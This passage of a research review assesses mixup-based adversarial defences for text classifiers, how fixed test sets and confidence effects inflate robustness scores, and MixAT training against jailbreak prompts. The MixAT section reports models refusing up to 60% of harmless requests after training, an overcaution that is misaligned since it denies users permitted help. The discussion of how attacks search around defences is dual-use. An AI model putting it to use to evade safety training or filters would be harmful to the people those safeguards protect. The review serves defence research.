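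The adversarial adapter learns from the same kind of data and may learn the same behaviour. AdpMixup could then score well by detecting which texts come from the attack and relying on reversed answers for those. An attacker who queried the combined model directly could search for alterations that it doesn't detect, or that shift β in the wrong direction. The reported results don't show how well the model would withstand such an attack.

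Nguyen and Le discuss AMDA but don't test AdpMixup against it. Both papers use RoBERTa, SST-2, IMDB and the same two attacks, but their published results don't show which method is better because Si and colleagues ran new attacks against each model. AdpMixup needs more computation per prediction as the number of adapters grows. Nguyen and Le reduce this by using the adversarial adapters only when a text looks suspicious. In a test where 15% of the inputs were adversarial, this lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 85.6% and missed a quarter of the adversarial texts.

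*I-GUARD* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025) changes only a small part of the model, without mixing. It uses interpretability methods to find the parameters most responsible for errors on adversarial texts, then fine-tunes only those. Like AdpMixup, it aims to improve accuracy on altered texts without reducing accuracy on the originals.

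## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Before testing any defence, Si and colleagues checked how much the choice of test affects the result. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, attacked it with PWWS and saved the adversarial examples as a fixed test set, on which the model scored 19.17%. Then they fine-tuned BERT again with a new random seed and no defence. The new model scored 44.98% on the saved set, but only 18.73% when they ran PWWS afresh. Someone using only the fixed set could therefore have reported a gain of about 26 points from changing the random seed.

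### Why a fixed test set flatters any new model

An attack stops as soon as the prediction changes, so most saved texts lie just past the first model's decision boundary. Retraining with a new seed shifts the boundary slightly, so the new model classifies many of these texts correctly. The new model has errors of its own, but the attack searched only for the first model's errors.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of this effect. In the SST-2 example, PWWS turned about 73% of the test sentences from right to wrong. Assuming the second model still got right everything the first one did, it recovered about 35% of those sentences. For the other combinations of model, dataset and attack, retraining alone recovered up to 79%, with the highest shares on the long IMDB reviews.

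Randomly hiding words can undo many attacks. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), hiding a random 5% of the words restored the correct prediction for up to 63% of adversarial texts on AG News, averaged over three attacks. We would expect this if the texts lie close to the model's decision boundary.

ADA also did well on the fixed sets, but Si and colleagues report that it still did poorly under fresh attacks. Fixed sets measure robustness to attackers who have to prepare texts on a different model, so the right baseline is a retrained model without a defence. In the SST-2 example, that baseline is about 45%, not 19%. AdpMixup's results need the same comparison because they come from fixed sets.

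### How much the scores vary by chance

The AMDA scores come from fresh attacks, so they don't have this problem, but they vary from one training run to the next. Si and colleagues report four plain RoBERTa models on IMDB, which scored 15.98%, 27.46%, 17.21% and 28.07% under fresh PWWS attacks. All four were tested on the same 488 reviews, so the 12-point spread comes from training, not from the choice of reviews. With 488 reviews, a score near 50% also has a sampling error of about 2.3 points.

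The paper has four plain runs for every pairing of model and attack on SST-2 and IMDB, which is enough to estimate how large a gain has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Si and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their scores. If m is the mean of the four runs and s their standard deviation, a fifth plain run should exceed

m + 3.18 × s × √(1 + 1/4)

only about once in 40 times, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The table compares this threshold with AMDA's after-attack accuracy, in per cent:

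| Model, dataset and attack | Four plain runs | Threshold | AMDA-TMix | AMDA-SMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, PWWS | 14.8 to 20.3 | 26.7 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| BERT, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.0 to 5.7 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 17.4 |
| BERT, IMDB, PWWS | 23.4 to 30.1 | 36.5 | 51.0 | 60.9 |
| BERT, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.6 to 3.5 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2, PWWS | 25.5 to 32.1 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.9 |
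| RoBERTa, SST-2, TextFooler | 3.3 to 9.3 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 16.8 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, PWWS | 16.0 to 28.1 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 55.1 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, TextFooler | 1.8 to 6.4 | 10.5 | 51.8 | 49.2 |

Thirteen of the 16 AMDA scores exceed the threshold. The other three are all AMDA-TMix scores, for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler and for RoBERTa on SST-2 under both attacks. The largest gains are far too large for a lucky seed to produce. However, the calculation assumes that AMDA varies about as much as plain training, which can't be checked because the paper gives only one score for each AMDA model.

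Some smaller effects therefore look doubtful. ADA seemed to reduce RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS from 28.07% to 24.80%, but two of the other plain runs scored below 18%. TMix on its own scored 44.06% in the same setting, just short of the threshold.

AMDA's lead over ADA is less certain than its lead over plain training. On IMDB, AMDA usually beats ADA by 14 points or more. On AG News under PWWS, the lead is about 3 points, or 21 to 23 of 760 items, and the paper has no repeated runs on that dataset.

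Small test sets remain common. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) samples 1,000 test texts per dataset for most of its attacks and 500 IMDB reviews for one comparison. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, argue for attacking the entire test set. Doing so removes one source of error, but the RoBERTa runs on IMDB suggest that repeating the training matters more than using the full test set.

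### Independent comparisons

Two other research groups have tested AMDA, both under the name MixADA and both with BERT. In their benchmark of defences, Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts from each of AG News and IMDB. Each attack could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, and had to keep a sentence similarity of at least 0.84. Attacks were also limited to 50 queries per word, or about 2,200 queries for an average AG News text and 10,400 for an average IMDB text. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler needs two to eight queries per word, so the query limit probably stopped few attacks.

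The table gives after-attack accuracy in per cent for some of the 11 defences. The last row gives AMDA's rank among all 11. The TextBugger attack combines synonyms with misspellings. PGD is another form of gradient-based training, and SAFER averages a model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of a text.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
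|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| ADA | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| AMDA | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| AMDA's rank | 4th | 6th | 10th | joint 10th | 11th | 10th |

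AMDA was more robust than plain BERT in every column, but ADA beat AMDA in four of the six columns, tied it in one, and trailed it by 0.2 points in the last. Mixing therefore gave no overall gain in robustness beyond that from the adversarial texts, and it seems to have lowered accuracy on AG News under TextBugger by about 7 points. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 94.3% for AMDA and 94.4% for ADA on AG News and 91.9% for both on IMDB.

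Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, used AMDA as a baseline for their own defence, which changes the attention step so that unusual tokens have less influence. They used the TextAttack toolkit's default settings, which for TextFooler put no limit on the share of words it may replace, and their description of the attacks mentions no cap on queries. DeepWordBug is a character-level attack that swaps, replaces, deletes and inserts letters. TA-VAT is a gradient-based method that sets limits token by token. In the last row, Hou and colleagues added 1,000 altered texts per epoch, made with the same attack that they used for the test. These are again after-attack accuracies in per cent, with AG News first and IMDB second:

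| Training of BERT | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 / 11.8 | 31.7 / 11.3 | 37.5 / 32.8 | 43.1 / 26.4 |
| AMDA | 35.6 / 16.7 | 35.4 / 11.8 | 38.2 / 33.4 | 46.8 / 30.0 |
| PGD | 36.8 / 26.2 | 40.5 / 17.4 | 47.6 / 32.0 | 48.7 / 27.2 |
| TA-VAT | 36.2 / 28.5 | 39.2 / 27.3 | 49.5 / 34.7 | 47.0 / 35.1 |
| FreeLB | 38.0 / 25.1 | 42.8 / 19.9 | 56.1 / 40.9 | 57.0 / 42.0 |
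| On the tested attack | 42.1 / 33.6 | 56.1 / 31.8 | 42.4 / 37.7 | 62.6 / 28.7 |

On AG News, AMDA came last of the five defences under every attack. On IMDB, it came last under two attacks, fourth under DeepWordBug, and third under PWWS. Across the two papers, FreeLB outperformed AMDA in 12 of 14 comparisons, even though it needs no adversarial texts.

Both groups were promoting their own methods, so they may have tuned AMDA less carefully. But Li and colleagues had no stake in whether ADA or AMDA did better, and their AMDA scores are close to those of Hou and colleagues wherever the two papers share a dataset and an attack. Neither group specifies in the main text whether it used TMix or SMix. The choice could matter on IMDB, where Si and colleagues found that AMDA-TMix barely helped BERT against TextFooler and AMDA-SMix helped more.

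Neither group tested AMDA on RoBERTa, so the most striking result, RoBERTa's rise from 6.35% to 51.84% on IMDB, still lacks an independent check. For BERT, the evidence now suggests that AMDA helps somewhat, mostly because of its adversarial texts, and that other methods usually help more.

The latest independent scores for AMDA seem to date from 2024. Wang and Lin's benchmark covers six datasets and eight defences but no form of mixup.

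### When an attack fails without a more robust model

Both PWWS and TextFooler use changes in the model's confidence to choose which words to replace. If the confidence hardly changes, they can fail even when there are replacements that would fool the model. The model then looks robust, but a different search could still find those replacements.

Li and colleagues show how large this effect can be with SAFER, which can combine its predictions on altered copies of a text by averaging their scores or by taking a majority vote. Its accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack was 31.8% with averaged scores and 78.6% with a majority vote. The underlying classifier was the same, but the votes were often nearly unanimous, so replacing one word usually didn't change the output available to the attack. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaged scores for testing a defence.

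A single model can have the same problem. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) shows that models appear much harder to attack when their confidence is either near 100% or near an even split between the classes. In both cases, the scores vary so little that the attack can't find a direction to search in.

Mixup changes a model's confidence on purpose, which could make AMDA look more robust against attacks that rely on confidence scores. This probably isn't the main explanation for the gains, because AMDA still trains on every real text with a hard label, which should keep its predictions well away from an even split. But Si and colleagues don't report their models' confidence scores or test an attack that works without them.

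Soft labels might also account for some of the gain. Label smoothing moves a fixed share of each label to the other classes without mixing texts. Wang and Lin tested an ordinary and an adversarial version on all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences, the same number that Si and colleagues used. Under TextFooler, the ordinary version raised BERT's accuracy from 6.59% to 12.25% and RoBERTa's from 7.80% to 11.64%. The adversarial version raised BERT's to 15.54% and RoBERTa's to 23.50%. Under the same attack, AMDA-SMix gained about 14 points with BERT and 11 with RoBERTa.

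Adversarial label smoothing improved RoBERTa by about 16 points, more than AMDA-SMix did, though the comparison is only approximate because the results come from different training runs. Smoothing took only 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as ordinary training, and it needs no attack beforehand. None of these papers tests ADA with smoothed labels, which would show whether mixing the texts contributes anything beyond softening the labels.

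Wang and Lin got their strongest results, above 40% on SST-2 under TextFooler, by dividing the class scores by a temperature of about 10 during training. These results raise the same concern about confidence. If the scores are not divided when the attack runs, they are far larger than in training, and the model is likely to be extremely confident.

### Attackers who know the defence

Si and colleagues tested AMDA only against attacks that use the model's predictions and scores. An attacker with full access to the model can also compute gradients, which show directly how much each word matters. AMDA adds nothing to the finished classifier that would interfere with this, so such an attack needs no special design.

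*WADBERT* (2026) tests a different BERT-based model, which detects attacks on websites, against four attacks that use only its outputs and one that uses gradients to rank words. The gradient-based attack had the highest success rate on both datasets. This single comparison can't separate the effect of the gradients from that of the replacement words, but the result is consistent with tests on images, where mixup did little against multi-step gradient attacks.

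An attacker could also know which synonyms the defender trained on and avoid them. DNE and ASCC, which rely on a synonym list, did worse when their list differed from the attacker's. In the same test by Li and colleagues, SAFER fell from 46.6% to 31.8%. The attacker's list still contained 70% of the words in the defender's and 73% of those words' synonyms, so a partial mismatch was enough to remove much of the protection. AMDA has no explicit list, but it learns from texts produced with the attacker's own synonyms, so its scores against the same attack reflect the favourable case where the synonyms match.

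### Misspellings, paraphrases and other unfamiliar attacks

AMDA offered practically no protection against DeepWordBug's misspellings. It improved on ordinary BERT by only 0.7 points on AG News and 0.6 on IMDB, while FreeLB gained 18.6 and 8.1 points. A misspelt word often breaks into unusual tokens, and synonym swaps don't prepare a model for those.

For AMDA on AG News, Hou and colleagues list an after-attack accuracy of 38.2% and an attack success rate of 50.5%. These figures are inconsistent, because with a clean accuracy of 94.3%, an after-attack accuracy of 38.2% implies a success rate of 59.5%. If the listed success rate is correct, the after-attack accuracy should be about 46.7%, a gain of 9 points. The IMDB result has no error of that size, but it shows almost no gain.

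In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, AMDA gained 11.9 points on AG News and 1.8 on IMDB against BERT-Attack. The benchmark's main text doesn't specify which attack generated AMDA's training texts, so it isn't clear whether AMDA had already been trained on examples from BERT-Attack.

Neither Si and colleagues nor the two independent groups tested paraphrase attacks, which rewrite the whole sentence and can change its word order and structure. Synonym swaps change neither, so there is little reason to expect adversarial texts made from synonyms to help much against paraphrases. Mixing alone gave only uneven protection even against synonym swaps.

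Testing against several kinds of attack isn't unusually difficult. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) tests another defence against several word-substitution attacks and one misspelling attack, with the same limits on replaced words as Li and colleagues. But the common toolkits are ageing. Wang and Lin note that TextAttack contains only attacks from before 2021, which is why their 2025 benchmark still uses TextFooler and TextBugger.

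### Do the altered texts keep their labels?

All these scores are meaningful only if the altered texts still deserve their original labels. Li and colleagues point out that most attacks can replace any number of words, and that a long list of candidate replacements for a word will include some that aren't synonyms. Si and colleagues didn't ask people to check the altered texts from their experiments.

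Hou and colleagues show how much depends on the definition of a synonym. They attacked ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on AG News with TextFooler and varied the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement. ProAttention is their own defence:

| Minimum word similarity | ALBERT | ALBERT with ProAttention | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 41.1% | 28.4 points |
| 0.5 (default) | 20.6% | 48.9% | 28.3 points |
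| 0.7 | 40.1% | 61.6% | 21.5 points |
| 0.9 | 79.0% | 82.7% | 3.7 points |

When attacks were limited to near-perfect synonyms, the undefended model kept 79% accuracy, so the defence had little left to improve. High similarity between word vectors doesn't guarantee the same meaning, and a strict similarity threshold also leaves the attacker fewer words to choose from. Even so, much of the model's apparent weakness and the defence's apparent gain depends on replacements that are only loosely similar.

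AMDA's gains may shrink in the same way. When PWWS attacked RoBERTa trained with AMDA-TMix on IMDB, it replaced almost 60% of the words on average, about six times the limit that Li and colleagues set for that dataset.

Invalid texts add noise and can also reward the wrong behaviour. When an attack replaces "funny" with "laughable", a model scores higher if it ignores the change, and ADA and AMDA train it to ignore such changes. Part of their gain could therefore come from the model paying less attention to words that matter.

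The 488 IMDB reviews come from a collection by Gardner and others, which pairs each review with a version that people edited slightly to reverse its label. The edited versions offer a simple test of whether a model has become robust to synonyms or merely less sensitive to words. A robust model should still change its answer on them, while a less sensitive one will often fail to. Si and colleagues used only the original reviews.

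## Does the method carry over to models that generate text?

AMDA protects classifiers, which give one answer for a whole text. Large language models such as Llama and Qwen generate text one token at a time. Like these classifiers, they compute a vector for every token at every layer, so averaging two texts inside them is easy, but deciding what the model should predict from the average is much harder.

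### Why sequences are harder to mix

During training, a generative model reads real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. So a 50-token answer supplies 50 labels instead of one, and each label is one of tens of thousands of possible tokens.

Averaging the labels position by position loses the dependencies between tokens. Suppose λ is 0.7 and the two answers are "Paris is the capital" and "Boil the rice first". The first averaged label is 70% "Paris" and 30% "Boil", and the second is 70% "is" and 30% "the". A program that drew each word separately from these labels would reproduce one of the two answers only about a quarter of the time. The rest of the time it would produce mixtures such as "Paris the rice capital". In a true 70/30 mixture of the two answers, "is" always follows "Paris", but the averaged labels don't contain that information.

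Hidden representations have a related problem. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Art of Mixology* that every prediction depends on the preceding context, so blending two texts mixes the meaning of each into the other's context. This can distort the information the model needs to predict the next token. They say this is why researchers have explored mixup less for generation than for classification, particularly when fine-tuning large language models.

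Contamination should depend on the layer where mixing happens. When it happens in a middle layer, attention in the layers above lets each position draw on blended vectors from earlier positions. No attention follows the last layer, so if mixing happens there, each vector that goes into the mix comes from a single clean context, and only the labels remain a problem.

### Mixing versions of the same sentence

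A translation model can avoid the label problem if the mixed sentences share one translation. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *AdvAug*, a year before AMDA, to stop synonyms from changing translations. In their example, a plane missed a home and a hospital in the first translation, but "landed at home and hospital" after one Chinese word was replaced with a synonym.

Their method makes several adversarial versions of a sentence pair by replacing individual words, then averages the word embeddings of two versions. Each word is replaced by exactly one other, so the versions have the same length and their positions line up. The training target is the model's own prediction for the unaltered sentence, which worked better than using the reference translation.

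Cheng and colleagues also mixed unrelated sentence pairs and averaged their targets, as in ordinary mixup. This brought only "marginal improvements" by itself, but it gave some further gain when combined with the first kind of mixing, which was the most important factor. The full method scored up to 4.9 points higher than an ordinary translation model on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

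This gives some support for mixing a text with altered versions of itself. However, mixing unrelated texts has a greater disadvantage in translation than in classification, because it requires averaging target sequences rather than class labels.

### Averaging at the last layer

*SFTMix* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied true mixup to current generative models during instruction tuning, the stage in which a pretrained model learns from examples to follow requests.

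SFTMix first tunes a reference model in the ordinary way and records how confidently it predicts each training answer at several points. It splits the examples at the median into a confident half and an unconfident half. It then tunes the target model, pairing examples from the two halves at random. For each position n, it averages the last layer's vectors Z and the one-hot labels Y for the next token:

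Z̃ₙ = λZₙᶜ + (1 − λ)Zₙᵘ

Ỹₙ = λYₙᶜ + (1 − λ)Yₙᵘ

The letters c and u mark the confident and the unconfident example. Mixing stops at the end of the shorter answer, and λ comes from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. The total loss is

loss = ordinary next-token loss + 0.2 × mixup loss.

Mixing at the last layer avoids contaminated contexts, and the ordinary loss keeps the model training on real sequences. The small weight on the mixup loss turned out to matter. The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4 as the judge. MT-Bench scores answers out of 10, and AlpacaEval-2 gives the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length:

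| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 4.36 | 8.7% |
| Ordinary loss + 0.2 × mixup loss | 4.58 | 10.3% |
| Ordinary loss + mixup loss | 4.41 | 8.3% |
| Mixup loss only | 4.51 | 7.3% |

With the small weight, SFTMix raised the MT-Bench score by 0.2 to 0.4 points in all seven combinations of model and dataset. Human judges preferred its answers in 42.5% of comparisons and answers from ordinary tuning in 26.5%. On medical questions, average accuracy rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Mistral, another open model.

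The choice of pairs also seems to matter. Xiao and colleagues replaced half of the training answers with better ones from GPT-4, then mixed good answers with poor ones. This lowered the scores on MT-Bench from 5.54 to 5.45 and on AlpacaEval-2 from 12.0% to 11.2%. The model's confidence in the two groups overlapped heavily, so the pairs were close to random with respect to confidence. A direct test with random pairs from the original data would have been more convincing.

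These gains are in answer quality. The main experiments include no attacks, so they don't show whether SFTMix makes a model more robust to them. The method also needs a full extra round of tuning for the reference model, although a smaller reference model worked about as well.

### Mixing to hide a text

Chen, Gao and colleagues use mixing to protect privacy. In split learning, a client with private texts and little computing power runs the first and last layers of a model, while a server runs the layers in between. The server never receives the texts but can often reconstruct them from the vectors and gradients that pass through it.

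Their method, MixGuard, sends the server blends of the private text and other texts. In a simplified version, let h be the private text's hidden representation and u that of another text. The client sends two messages:

1.5h + 0.8u and 0.5h + 0.8u.

If the server's layers were linear, subtracting its second output from its first would cancel u and leave exactly the output for h. Real layers aren't linear, so the client gets an approximation, which a small extra network corrects. The actual method uses three texts and three messages by default. It also scrambles the messages with a secret matrix, inserts random tokens into most texts and adds noise to the gradients.

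MixGuard avoids the problem of averaging labels because the client separates the blend before computing the loss, so the model predicts only the private text's own target. But the server's layers still process contaminated contexts.

Chen, Gao and colleagues tested it on four classification and four generation tasks. They compared it with a naive form of mixing based on Mixup-Transformer, which averages BERT's output vectors. Each cell gives the score out of 100 for training without splitting, then for naive mixing, then for MixGuard:

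| Task | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 83.8 / 49.8 / 84.6 | 84.5 / 74.2 / 83.9 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 95.6 / 79.6 / 95.2 | 96.3 / 96.4 / 95.3 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 86.3 / 74.8 / 88.0 | 86.0 / 83.1 / 83.6 |
| Inference (RTE) | 87.0 / 71.5 / 86.6 | 78.3 / 72.6 / 78.3 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 46.9 / 46.1 / 45.5 | 25.4 / 22.5 / 23.6 |
| Describing data (WebNLG) | 43.2 / 42.3 / 39.7 | 42.8 / 40.8 / 41.7 |
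| Summaries (SAMSum) | 53.4 / 53.9 / 53.2 | 52.4 / 51.9 / 51.7 |
| Writing code (CodeAlpaca) | 53.6 / 53.4 / 54.3 | 51.4 / 51.8 / 50.2 |

MixGuard stayed within about four points of ordinary training on every task. Naive mixing did little harm to generation but much more to classification, especially with Qwen. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument about contaminated contexts. The paper gives few details of the naive version, so the reason isn't clear.

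Other tests of MixGuard support the argument better. Raising the number of mixed texts from 3 to 10 lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 44.3% to 40.7%, while accuracy on CoLA stayed between 83.6% and 85.2%. Training without first preparing the correcting network lowered accuracy by 16 points on the maths problems and by less than two on CoLA. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since three maths runs with apparently the same default settings scored 45.5%, 44.3% and 43.1%.

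The attacks in this study try to recover private text rather than change the model's answers. Against one of them, MixGuard reduced the overlap between the recovered and original maths problems from 0.76 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is strong evidence of privacy, but it is not evidence of robustness to synonyms or harmful prompts.

### A similar name for a different method

*LM-mixup* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to combine several poor texts on one topic into a single better one, rather than averaging vectors. The training data pair each good text with 2 to 20 deliberately degraded versions. Reinforcement learning then rewards output that is high-quality, close in meaning to the good text, and correctly formatted.

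This method uses no mixing weight or soft label, and it produces ordinary, readable text. Deng and colleagues use it to improve instruction data. Training on about 10,000 examples, some original and some rewritten this way, matched or beat training on the full pool of 300,000. This is useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't test interpolation. inversedMixup averages vectors, but Kong and colleagues use their language model only to write training sentences for BERT.

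### Adversarial prompts with small shifts

The defence for generative models most similar to AMDA may be MixAT (mixed adversarial training). *MIXAT* (2025) concerns prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. "Mixed" here refers to combining two kinds of adversarial change, not two examples.

One kind is discrete: a rephrased version x′ of a harmful request x. The other is continuous: a small shift δ of the prompt's embeddings, as in gradient-based adversarial training. MixAT applies the shift on top of the rephrased request, so its training points are

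x′ + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The training procedure searches for the shift that makes a harmful answer most likely. It then updates the model to reduce

log P(harmful answer | x′ + δ) − log P(safe answer | x′ + δ) − log P(normal answer | normal prompt),

averaged over the training data. The first two terms make the harmful answer less likely and the safe one more likely. The third preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. By default, half of the batches start from rephrased requests and half from the plain ones.

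The robustness test used 40 harmful requests, presented directly and through six kinds of attack. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, so lower is better. The second is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. These come from XSTest, which detects models that refuse too much, so higher is better:

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
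|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100% / 98.8% | 90.0% / 98.0% | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 98.8% |
| Shifts only | 67.5% / 50.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 82.5% / 42.0% |
| Rephrased requests only | 77.5% / 94.0% | 70.0% / 84.4% | 85.0% / 71.6% | 100% / 92.0% |
| Both, in separate batches | 22.5% / 47.2% | 37.5% / 32.8% | – | – |
| MixAT | 15.0% / 74.0% | 25.0% / 40.0% | 15.0% / 40.4% | 7.5% / 47.2% |

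Training with MixAT makes models far more robust than training with either of its parts alone, but it also makes them much less helpful. After MixAT, Llama3-8B refused 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 2% before. Scores for following open-ended instructions also fell, by 7 to 23 points out of 100 across the four models. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by only 0.4 to 2.1 points, so most of the damage would not show up in a test of knowledge alone.

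Part of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests, including harmless ones, but that can't explain all of it. Llama3-8B trained with shifts alone refused almost as many harmless requests, yet at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of the harmful ones.

The test has only 40 requests, so each one changes the result by 2.5 points. The advantage over training on both kinds in separate batches is three requests for Zephyr and five for Llama3, which is weak evidence at best. The paper's text gives 12.5% for Zephyr where its table has 15.0%, and its abstract reports less than 20% although the result for Llama3-8B is 25%. Neither discrepancy changes the main result, since the gap to the single-part methods is at least 18 requests on every model.

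Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11 in computation, compared with $20 for shifts alone and $192 for an earlier method that trains on optimised prompts. MixAT was cheaper than shifts alone because it trained for 300 steps instead of 760, not because each step takes less work. Adding a slower kind of adversarial prompt to MixAT's training reduced the share of successful attacks on Zephyr to 7.5%, but increased the cost on the same hardware from about $11 to $80.

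### What MixAT shares with AMDA

Both methods start from discrete adversarial texts and add training points that correspond to no real text. But MixAT moves a short way in the most harmful direction and keeps the target answer unchanged, with no random partner, mixing weight or soft label. This makes it closer to FreeLB started from an adversarial text.

Dropping the averaged labels makes sense for this task. Averaging the labels of a refusal and a recipe would train the model to begin its reply partly with "I can't" and partly with "Boil", but when it generates text, it has to pick one token and continue from it.

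As with AMDA, the scoring probably exaggerates how much better the combination is than its parts. A request counts as lost if any one attack succeeds, so a defence with one large gap scores poorly even if it blocks the other attacks. On Zephyr, training on rephrased requests blocked nearly all rephrasing attacks of the kind used in training, but an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens still succeeded 55% of the time. Shifts alone reduced that figure to 12.5%, but a different rephrasing attack still succeeded 55% of the time.

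Attacking the model again as it trains hurt AMDA but helped MixAT. When MixAT instead used fixed examples made with the original model, the share of successful attacks roughly doubled, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3. This is another reason to doubt that AMDA's failure with repeated attacks holds generally.

### Filters and other current classifiers

Mixup needs less adaptation for a content filter, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks harmful ones. A filter is a classifier, so a mixture of two texts can have a soft label such as 70% harmful. This works even if the filter is a generative model that replies with a single verdict, since it has only one position to predict.

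The existing results for AMDA don't show how well this would work, because they come from older encoders, mainly on film reviews and news. Someone trying to get past a filter can also rewrite the entire request instead of swapping words. Naive mixing reduced Qwen's performance on classification tasks, so what works in BERT may not work in a newer model, although that experiment used mixing to hide data, not to improve training.

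A useful test would train one current filter in four separate ways: with ordinary fine-tuning, with adversarial texts, with adversarial texts plus mixup, and with adversarial texts plus small worst-case shifts. It would then run fresh attacks on each version and count how many harmless requests each one blocks. MixAT's results on XSTest show why the count of blocked harmless requests is needed.
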